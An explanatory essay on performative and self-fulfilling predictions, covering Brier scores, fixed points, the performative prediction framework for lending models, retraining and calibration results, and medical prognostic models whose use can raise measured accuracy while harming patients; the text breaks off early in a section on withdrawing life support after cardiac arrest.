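# Performative and self-fulfilling predictions: when AI forecasts influence the events they predict

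## How a forecast can change the event it predicts

A performative prediction is one that, once announced or acted on, changes the chance of what it predicts. For example, a published election poll can lead some people to vote and others to stay home. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) observed that forecasts of Halley's comet do not affect its path. Forecasts about people can affect what happens, because those people, or somebody with power over them, may read the forecasts. Economists and sociologists argued about the consequences for much of the twentieth century. Machine learning researchers developed a mathematical framework for the subject in 2020, and it has become more pressing now that AI systems make forecasts and give advice.

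A performative prediction can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted event more likely, or self-defeating, making it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the self-fulfilling kind with a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The site then shows the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Their example of a self-defeating prediction is a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

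Whether a forecast becomes more or less likely to come true depends on how people act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital forecasts. A warning that a patient will soon be readmitted prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive. A forecast can also change the outcome without being published. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases to work on first. The score affects which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and therefore how strong each case becomes. They also recount the history of the word "performative" in economic sociology, where Michel Callon argued that economic theories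 help to make the markets they describe. The standard example is a formula for pricing stock options that became more accurate as traders adopted it.

### Scoring a forecast that cannot touch the event

Any scheme for marking forecasts gives forecasters something to aim at besides the truth. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out what a forecast would do to the score than to work out whether it would rain. He proposed a score that gave them no reason to. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 standing for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", so his figures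 come out twice as large.)

Suppose ten days each have a 30% chance of rain, and it rains on three of them. A forecaster who says 30% every day is off by 0.7 on each wet day and by 0.3 on each dry one. The squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, and their average over the ten days is 0.21. Forecasting 10% every day gives 0.25, and so does forecasting 50%. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that anyone who says 50% about everything gets 0.25. Forecasting a 0% chance of rain every day gives 0.30.

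The squaring matters here. If the Bureau had averaged the plain gaps, the honest forecaster would have scored 0.42 and the one who flatly denied rain 0.30, so the scheme would have paid people to exaggerate. With squares, the expected score for a forecast *p*, when the true chance is *q*, comes to

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the penalty for announcing something other than *q*. The second depends only on the event, and is largest for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A forecaster with no influence on the weather cannot change the second term but can reduce the first to zero by announcing *q*. So as long as the forecast does not affect the event, honest reporting gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

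Calibration is a weaker property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell when rain was more likely, but their probabilities were too high.

The forecaster who said 30% on all ten days, by contrast, was perfectly calibrated but knew nothing about any particular day. Brier's paper includes a matching sample of ten real forecasts, with rain on three occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The real forecasters did better, scoring a little under 0.10, because they could tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

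### A forecast that people react to

Now let the forecast reach the people it is about. Every Friday a local paper prints the chance that Saturday's concert will sell out, and readers who see a high number hurry to buy. Suppose that the true chance of a sell-out is 30% plus half of whatever the paper announces. A rule of this kind is a response function: it gives, for each forecast announced, the true chance of the event once people have reacted. Written out, it is

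*R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If the paper prints 20%, the true chance becomes 40%, so the forecast is too low. If it prints 90%, the true chance becomes 75%, so the forecast is too high. The forecast is correct only if it equals the chance it produces, which means *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only solution is *p* = 0.6, or 60%. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

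The paper could get there by trial and error. Say it starts at 20% and each week prints the chance that the previous week's number produced. It will print 40%, then 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. The distance to 60% halves every time, because only half of any change in the forecast passes into the event. (If more than the whole of a change passed through, the same procedure would carry the paper away from the fixed point.)

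The 60% forecast is accurate partly because the paper's readers responded to it. If the paper had printed 0%, the chance would have been 30%, so the concert did not have a 60% chance all along.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the search for such a number was hopeless, at least in economics. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), he used a stay at Harvard to write a book appraising business forecasting, which he published in Austria in 1928. He complained that an economy is too complicated to show regular patterns. His more fundamental complaint was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

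His illustration was Sherlock Holmes on the run from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should get off early; if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on; and the guessing has no natural end. Morgenstern thought that a whole economy of people guessing at one another could only be worse. (He later wrote the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann, and the same chase appears in it.)

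This argument leaves out the possibility that the forecasts settle down, as they do in the concert example. There too, every forecast provokes a reaction and every correction provokes another, but the corrections get smaller. Holmes is a special case because he wants the forecast to be wrong, so any forecast that states with certainty where he will get off will be false if he reads it.

Twenty years later, Merton examined the opposite case, forecasts that come true when they otherwise would not have. In his parable, set in 1932, a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and defined it narrowly, as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He discussed the "suicidal prophecy", which makes itself false, only in a footnote.

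Merton mainly wanted to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and most jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to work for employers facing a strike, and the unionists then pointed to the strikebreaking as proof. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. He also saw that such a process helps a forecaster's reputation, because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right".

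Merton's requirement that the belief start out false is awkward. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd and find that it fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so Biggs speaks of beliefs that are false or arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of those involved misread what happened and think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers don't meet this condition, because they know that they all keep left because they expect the others to. Writers on machine learning mostly use "self-fulfilling" more loosely, for any prediction that raises the chance of its own event. That sense is more useful for forecasts stated as probabilities. The 60% forecast printed in the concert example was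 never false, but it still helped to fill the hall.

Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern in a 1954 paper, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another that year. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts, which change what suppliers expect and therefore how much they bring to market, which in turn changes the price. All three concluded that a correct public forecast can still exist when people react to it, and the core of the proof, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, is simple enough to work out by hand.

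The response curve can be drawn in a square, with the announced forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting chance running from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and result agree along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because no chance is lower than 0. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because no chance is higher than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and every point where they meet is a fixed point. There may be more than one, which matters a good deal for bank runs. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

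So Morgenstern was wrong about what is possible in principle, but that may not help a working forecaster much. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to calculate the right public forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. He also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group made up entirely of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, his model allows a correct public forecast even where no correct private one was available. The obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. A good record in such a group may not be a sign of insight, since a forecaster can be right simply because people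 believed the forecast.

The existence proof also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The argument from the square also fails if the curve has a break. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover 80% of the time when the published chance of Dover is below 50%, and 20% of the time when it is 50% or more. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, so any published chance would be wrong.

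Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the break by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 49% and 51%, Holmes ends up in Dover half the time and the announcements average 50%. Anyone who groups both numbers as "about 50%" will find them calibrated. Perdomo's theorem is much more general than this example. It also answers the objection that the forecaster would need to know the response function, because the forecaster can learn from the outcomes of its own past forecasts, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

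He acknowledges that such calibration may be worth little. Forecasts can pass every test of it and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. They can even have the largest expected error of all the candidate forecasts when each is judged against the outcomes it would itself cause.

### The score when the forecast moves the event

The argument for honesty under the Brier score assumed that the forecast did not affect the event, so the forecaster could not change the term *q*(1 − *q*). The concert forecast does affect the event, so *R*(*p*) replaces *q* in the formula. The expected score becomes 0.30 − 0.10*p*, which falls, and so improves, as the forecast rises to 100%.

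| Announced chance of a sell-out | True chance after readers react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A newspaper that prints a forecast of 60% is right about the probability, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. A newspaper that prints 100% is overconfident, since the event fails to happen one week in five, yet it gets a better score of 0.20 (lower is better). Overconfidence adds 0.04 to its score, but an 80% event is easier to predict than a 60% one, which lowers the score by 0.08.

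Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that when a forecast can change the event, there are two ways to predict well. One is learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it is. The other is steering, which means choosing a forecast at least partly for its effect on the event. The accuracy score alone cannot distinguish the two.

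## A lender's risk score that alters the risk

A bank's model gives a loan applicant a high chance of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The larger repayments make default even more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this example to introduce the mathematical framework on which most later work builds. The bank's estimate may have fitted its old records well, but it is too low once the bank acts on it, because the borrowers in those records paid a lower rate.

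The bank could fix part of this problem fairly simply by making its forecast depend on the interest rate it plans to charge, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They consider a second effect harder to fix. Applicants who know about the model may change their finances to look safer, for instance by altering their payment patterns, and the correlations the model learned from old records then stop holding.

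A response function, like the one for the concert, turns one announced number into one true chance. A bank's model scores everybody, and its use can change both what applicants' records look like and how many of them default. So Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map. For each model the bank might adopt, the map gives the whole population of records that would result. They write it *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the records that its own use produces:

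PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Here *z* is one borrower's record and *ℓ* is the penalty for the model's error on it, such as the squared gap in the Brier score. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecast and the records the bank will check it against. Ordinary training treats the records as fixed.

A model can then be the best in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the records that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the records that its own use would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. A bank can retrain on its current records and see whether it gets the same model back. To check optimality, it would need to know how every other model would perform after changing borrowers'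 behaviour in its own way, and the bank has no records of that.

The basic framework also assumes that borrowers respond to each model as if it were the first one the bank had ever used. That is a strong assumption for lending, because a borrower bankrupted by last year's interest rate is still bankrupt this year. Later papers relax this assumption.

### Three forecasts for the same borrower

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal one can differ. The coin can stand for a borrower, with heads meaning default. Each borrower has one feature, *X*, which is 1 for a poor payment record and −1 for a good one. The model's forecast of default is 0.5 + *θX*, and the true chance is

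0.5 + *μX* + *εθX*.

*μ* measures how much the payment record matters apart from the forecast, and *ε* is the share of the forecast's distance from 50% that is added to the true chance of default. This example sets both to 0.2, which gives default rates far above any real bank's but keeps the arithmetic simple. For a borrower with a poor record, the forecast is 0.5 + *θ* and the true chance of default is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*.

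Before the bank used any model, 70% of these borrowers defaulted. A model trained in the ordinary way on those records forecasts 70%, the bank reacts, and 74% default. The stable forecast must equal the default rate it produces, so 0.5 + *θ* = 0.7 + 0.2*θ*, which gives *θ* = 0.25 and a forecast of 75%. The optimal forecast minimizes the expected squared error, which is 0.25 − 0.4*θ* + 0.6*θ*². The minimum is at *θ* = 1/3, which gives a forecast of 83.3%, although only 76.7% of these borrowers will default.

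| Model | Forecast | True chance | Penalty for the gap | Unpredictability of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

Like the newspaper's forecast of 100%, the bank's false forecast scores better because it makes the event easier to predict. If the bank raises its forecast from 75% to 76%, the true chance rises to 75.2%, and squaring the gap of 0.8 of a percentage point gives a penalty of 0.000064. The gain in predictability is about 0.001, some sixteen times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, so raising the forecast beyond a certain point, 83.3% in this example, makes the score worse.

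The optimal model understates the risk for borrowers with good records. It forecasts that 16.7% of them will default, where the stable model forecasts 25%, and 23.3% do. Compared with the stable model, about 17 more in every thousand borrowers with poor records default, and about 17 fewer in every thousand with good records. If the two groups are the same size, the total number of defaults doesn't change. The bank gets its lower error by shifting defaults from borrowers with good records to those with poor ones.

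The incentive reverses if the forecast is self-defeating. Suppose the bank offers debt advice to applicants in proportion to their risk, so that *ε* is −0.2. The stable forecast for a borrower with a poor record is then 66.7%, and the optimal one is 64.3%, with a true chance of 67.1%. A higher forecast now moves the true chance closer to 50%, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The bank therefore scores best by understating the risk, and so gives the borrower slightly less help than it would with an honest forecast.

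### How retraining works, and when it settles

A bank that keeps refitting its model to its latest records will approach a forecast of 75% and never reach 83.3%. It starts by forecasting 70%, and 74% of poor-record borrowers default. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. When it then forecasts 74.8%, 74.96% default. As with the concert forecast, the distance to the fixed point shrinks each time, here by a factor of five. Once the forecast is 75%, the new records match it, and the bank cannot tell from them that a less truthful forecast would have had a smaller error.

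The bank could get to 75% faster. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that in a linear model like this one, two rounds of retraining are enough to reveal how strong the influence is. The forecast rose by 4 points and then by 0.8, so *ε* is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2. From this the bank can calculate the stable forecast directly. It could also calculate the optimal one, so a lender can learn how to steer its borrowers just by watching its own model change between versions. The method assumes that nothing else changes between the two rounds. If a recession starts in that time, the ratio combines its effect with the model's.

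The main theorem of the 2020 paper says when retraining converges in general. It puts two conditions on the loss. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that if one plots it against the parameters it forms a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount *γ*. It must also be smooth, meaning that the slope of the bowl changes by at most *β* for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. The remaining condition is on the world. When the parameters change by one unit, the records may shift by at most *ε*, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of soil. Retraining then converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, provided that

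*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Suppose the bank changes its parameters by a distance *d*. The records shift by at most *εd*, so the slope of the loss at the old lowest point changes by at most *βεd*. If the loss has curvature *γ*, its lowest point then moves by at most *βεd*/*γ*. When *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is its squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, and the condition becomes the one from the concert example, that a change in the forecast must change the event by a smaller amount.

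Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss has no curvature and equals the outcome *y* times the parameter *θ*, where *θ* must lie between −1 and 1. If *y* is positive, the loss is lowest at *θ* = −1, and if *y* is negative, it is lowest at *θ* = 1. Suppose also that using the model makes *y* = *εθ*. Unless *θ* starts at exactly zero, retraining moves it back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, even if *ε*, the strength of the model's influence, is tiny.

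A cut-off causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a bank gives a payment holiday to everyone with a predicted default risk of 50% or more, the holiday always prevents default, and everyone else defaults. If the bank forecasts 0%, everyone defaults. It then retrains and forecasts 100%, and nobody defaults. No forecast is stable, and if the bank keeps retraining on the latest batch, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever. Real responses are less extreme, but cut-offs are common wherever an institution decides who gets help.

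The 2020 paper includes a simulation of applicants gaming a credit-scoring model. It started with a real credit data set, and the simulated applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Whether they defaulted stayed as it was in the original data. The simulation therefore didn't test the loan example, because it had no interest rate that drove anyone into default. Better evidence of harm in real deployments comes from hospitals and schools.

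### Retraining towards the worst forecast

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the parameters of the stable and optimal models lie within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. This bound made retraining look like a reasonable way to get close to the optimum.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this reassurance can be empty. In their counterexample, *L* is so large that the limit allows the stable model to be almost anywhere, and the stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The example can be pictured as a shop deciding how much to promote a product. Let *θ* be the amount of promotion and *z* the demand, and let the loss be *θ*²/2 − *θz*, the cost of promoting minus the sales it brings in. Suppose demand is always three-quarters of the promotion.

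The shop starts with promotion at *θ* = 2 and observes demand of 1.5. If demand were fixed at 1.5, the best level of promotion would be 1.5, so the shop cuts back to 1.5. Demand then falls to 1.125, and the shop cuts back again. Promotion shrinks towards zero, the only stable point. Each cut is the best response to the latest demand data, but it raises the shop's true loss, which is −*θ*²/4 once demand has responded. The loss rises from −1 to −0.56 and then −0.32, and approaches 0, the highest value it can take.

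The same thing can happen when the loss is forecasting error. Suppose borrowers are so sensitive to the interest rate that their chance of default is 10% plus four-fifths of whatever the bank forecasts. A bank that starts at 90% and retrains will get these results:

| Round | Forecast | True chance of default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 2 | 82% | 75.6% | 0.189 |
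| 3 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 0.211 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 66.4% | 0.225 |
| In the limit | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Each round, the forecast gets closer to the default rate it produces, but the expected squared error grows. At 50% the forecast matches the default rate exactly, and the expected error is the largest that any forecast could give. The error is much lower at either extreme. A forecast of 0% produces a default rate of 10%, and one of 100% produces a default rate of 90%, with an expected error of 0.10 in both cases. Squared error therefore gives the bank no reason to choose one over the other, although borrowers would certainly prefer the lower default rate.

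Miller and colleagues trace the problem to the strength of the response. Under a further condition on how the world responds to models that lie between two others, they prove that the performative risk is bowl-shaped as long as *ε* is no more than *γ*/(2*β*). This is half the level up to which retraining is sure to converge. Between the two thresholds, retraining will converge, but possibly to a point where the performative risk peaks. For squared error on a single number, the lower threshold means that the event shifts by half as much as the forecast. The newspaper's concert forecast was exactly at this threshold, which is why its expected score was a straight line, with no minimum or maximum between 0% and 100%.

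"Outside the Echo Chamber" compares a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and find them convincing. It proposes that the bank stop adapting to each new batch of data and instead estimate the distribution map, which describes how borrowers respond to different models. The bank then chooses the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. This can work well as optimisation, and in some cases the risk is bowl-shaped however strongly the model influences borrowers. But the bank is also steering borrowers, because it chooses a model partly for how they will respond to it.

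### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A bank might settle for forecasts that are calibrated after borrowers have reacted to them, rather than seek the lowest possible error. About 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk of default would then default. Perdomo showed in 2025 that randomised forecasts can achieve this calibration however people react. Finding such forecasts often takes about as much data and computing as an ordinary prediction problem where nobody reacts.

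One method he uses, an algorithm called K29, bases each new forecast on past errors. When a new applicant arrives, the computer tests a candidate forecast *p* against earlier cases, giving more weight to those in which the applicant was similar and the forecast was close to *p*. It then adds up the weighted errors (outcome minus forecast). A positive total means that forecasts near *p* have been too low for similar applicants. If the total is still positive when *p* is 100%, the computer forecasts 100%, and if it is already negative when *p* is 0%, the computer forecasts 0%. Otherwise, it searches for the value of *p* that makes the total zero.

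This rule guarantees calibration even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that makes the forecaster look worst, so it also covers ordinary borrowers, who are a milder case. After a training period, the bank keeps every version of its forecasting rule and picks one at random for each new applicant. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many groups at once, such as applicants of a certain age and income. The proof allows the forecasts to change whether people default, but not the features they apply with, so it covers the effect of the interest rate but not applicants who tidy up their finances before applying.

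Perdomo then shows that this kind of calibration leads to stability. If the forecasts are calibrated with respect to a set of rival forecasting rules, none of the rivals would have had a noticeably lower squared error on the records that the forecasts produced. A bank that tested those rivals on its own books would conclude that it was right to keep its model, but it still wouldn't know how the rivals would have performed if it had used them.

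His warning that such calibration may be of little use rests on a simple example. Suppose all applicants look the same on paper, and their chance of default follows the bank's forecast almost exactly. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and if it is above 50%, the true chance is one point lower. A forecast of 30% produces a true chance of 31%, and one of 80% produces 79%. No single forecast is correct, because the response jumps at 50%, as Holmes's does.

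The bank can use the same remedy as Holmes's forecaster and toss a coin for each applicant to decide whether to announce 50% or 50.1%. Applicants told 50% default 51% of the time, and those told 50.1% default 49.1% of the time, so the average default rate matches the average forecast of 50.05%. Each forecast is still off by one percentage point, but by moving the two closer together the bank can pass any calibration test that doesn't depend on sharply distinguishing them.

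The expected squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, which is also the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. If the bank had forecast 0%, only 1% of applicants would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.01. A forecast of 100% would have given the same error, with 99% defaulting. The error of the calibrated forecasts is 25 times as large as in either of these cases, and about as large as any forecast could have produced.

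Default was almost entirely predictable, and the bank's own forecasts kept it random. An auditor who had only the bank's records could not tell. They would see forecasts close to 50%, a default rate close to 50%, and no pattern in who defaulted, and would naturally conclude that default is a matter of luck and that the bank is honest about it. The example is extreme, since hardly anything except the forecast determines the outcome, and it does not show how often real forecasters are in this position. It does show that calibration alone cannot rule it out.

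Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer the outcome. That follows if accuracy is the goal, but a bank that aims only for accuracy has no basis for choosing whether to steer towards 1% or 99%. He acknowledges that one can change the goal by choosing a loss function that rewards the outcomes people want.

### Models trained on data they helped to produce

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) weaken the conditions under which retraining settles down. They allow the model to change borrowers' features as well as their outcomes, in any way. A single stable model may then not exist. They note that even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, like computing equilibria in games, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such problems.

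They avoid this problem by letting the bank choose at random among several models. Many standard training methods have low regret, which means that over a long run they do almost as well as the best single model in hindsight for the same data. Suppose the bank runs such a method and then picks at random among all the versions it has used. This mixture will produce data similar to the data from the whole run, on which no single model would have done much better, so the mixture is approximately stable.

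In the payment holiday example, a bank that retrains only on its latest batch swings between forecasts of 0% and 100%. A bank that retrains on all its data so far starts with the same two forecasts, but its later ones average over all the batches. They are 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and they close in on 50%. Keeping old data is common, which may help explain why feedback loops in real systems don't run out of control more often.

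The bank has to try each new version of a model on real people, however, so *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach a stable mixture with few versions. Neither result shows how good the mixture is compared with the optimum, so a stable mixture may still maximize the loss, as in Miller and colleagues' work.

Hardt is more optimistic about where retraining leads. He assumes that part of each outcome depends on the model and part doesn't, such as the intrinsic quality of a video on a site that recommends videos. If the model's influence is very strong, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. But he shows that penalizing large predictions, or rescaling them after each round, stops this growth. The predictions then become proportional to the part that the model doesn't affect, even if that part is much smaller,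 so the ranking is right even though the absolute numbers may be wrong. If clicks depend 90% on where the site places a video and 10% on its quality, this kind of retraining will eventually rank the videos by quality.

The ranking result assumes that the model influences everyone equally, which is doubtful for borrowers. Hardt's own formula for unequal influence shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose the part of the default risk that the model doesn't affect is 20% for one borrower and 30% for another. The first is poor, and half of her forecast risk is added to her chance of default. The second has savings, and only a tenth is added. The stable forecasts are 0.2/(1 − 0.5), or 40%, for the first borrower and 0.3/(1 − 0.1), or 33%, for the second. The first borrower was safer before the bank scored them but ends up with the worse score, and the recorded default rates will match the forecasts.

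Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Some researchers have warned that this leads to "model collapse", in which quality degrades with each generation. In his analysis, including a fixed share of fresh human text in every round prevents it. If a tenth of the training text is fresh and the latest model writes the rest, the distance between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 12% after twenty rounds.

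Keeping all the old synthetic text slows this down. With the same tenth of fresh text in each round's additions, the model would eventually need about a thousand times as many rounds to halve the remaining distance. Both figures assume unlimited data in each round and a supply of human text that the models haven't influenced. That supply becomes harder to guarantee as more people write with the models' help.

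In practice, each round of retraining uses a limited sample, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how chance errors in one round affect the next. If a bank's sample happens to contain too many defaults, its next model will overestimate the risk of default. The bank will then charge higher rates, which will cause some of the extra defaults the model predicted. Those defaults will appear in the next sample, however large it is. The uncertainty in the final model therefore includes errors from earlier rounds, which the usual formulas omit.

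The size of the problem depends on how much of each error carries over. For the bank whose borrowers pass on four-fifths of every forecast, the carried-over errors would eventually make the true margin of error about 1.7 times the one it calculates from its latest sample, so its "95%" confidence intervals would contain the stable forecast only about 76% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested their corrected intervals on synthetic data, on a simulation based on a study of school pupils, and on a language model system that learns which responses to sample and then trains on the results. In all three settings, the usual intervals could miss the stable point far more often than they should, even though they were close to correct for the narrower task of estimating which model best fits the latest batch of data.

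## Medical and school predictions that were acted on

Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, exist partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help them. Those patients then get less treatment, and if more would have helped some of them, their deaths will look like evidence that the score was right. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can harm patients in this way without losing measured accuracy.

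### A model that scores better after doing harm

In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to cut down because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months, then treats only the patients with the better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it was helping and treats only patients who don't benefit.

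Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours, while survival for slow-growing ones is 60% with or without it. The model learned from patients who all had radiotherapy, so it forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones.

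| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing (forecast 60%) | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing (forecast 40%) | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises. Patients with slow-growing tumours now make up 75% of survivors, up from 60%, so growth rate predicts survival better than before. The Brier score also improves, for the same reason as in the concert example, even though the forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high.

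The formal result applies whenever the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups of which only one is treated, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment goes to the patients with better forecasts and never makes anyone's outlook worse, the AUC can't fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that loses it, using the model also harms that group. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model did on the old records, so a high score on them doesn't protect against this harm.

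A fall in the AUC, by contrast, can be good news. Suppose nobody used to get cholesterol-lowering drugs, and doctors start giving them to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks and becomes harder to tell apart from everyone else. The AUC falls because the patients are doing better, and a hospital that watches only the AUC might drop the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list what a change means in each case:

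| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

(They call a model self-fulfilling whenever its AUC doesn't fall after deployment. That is a different test from whether its predictions make the predicted event more likely.)

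A calibration check would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example, at least at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed anyone's chances, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for deciding treatment.

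The problem arises when the hospital notices the mismatch and updates the model, as many experts on model monitoring recommend. Refitted to the new records, the model correctly forecasts 20% for fast-growing tumours, and it is now stable because the treatment rule stays the same. Its forecast now includes the 20 extra deaths as part of the expected outcome for these tumours.

These results come from theory and simulation, with no patient data. In simulations with treatment effects in ranges the authors consider reasonable, some harmful models' AUC rose by more than 0.1. The table of cases may not apply exactly in practice, because real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one and real models use more than one yes-or-no feature. The results still undermine the common practice of monitoring a deployed model by its predictive performance, which is also what American and European regulators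 mostly call for in their guidance.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors worry most about such predictions when a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old man who doesn't wake up after doctors restart his heart. Tests suggest severe brain damage. His family and doctors agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

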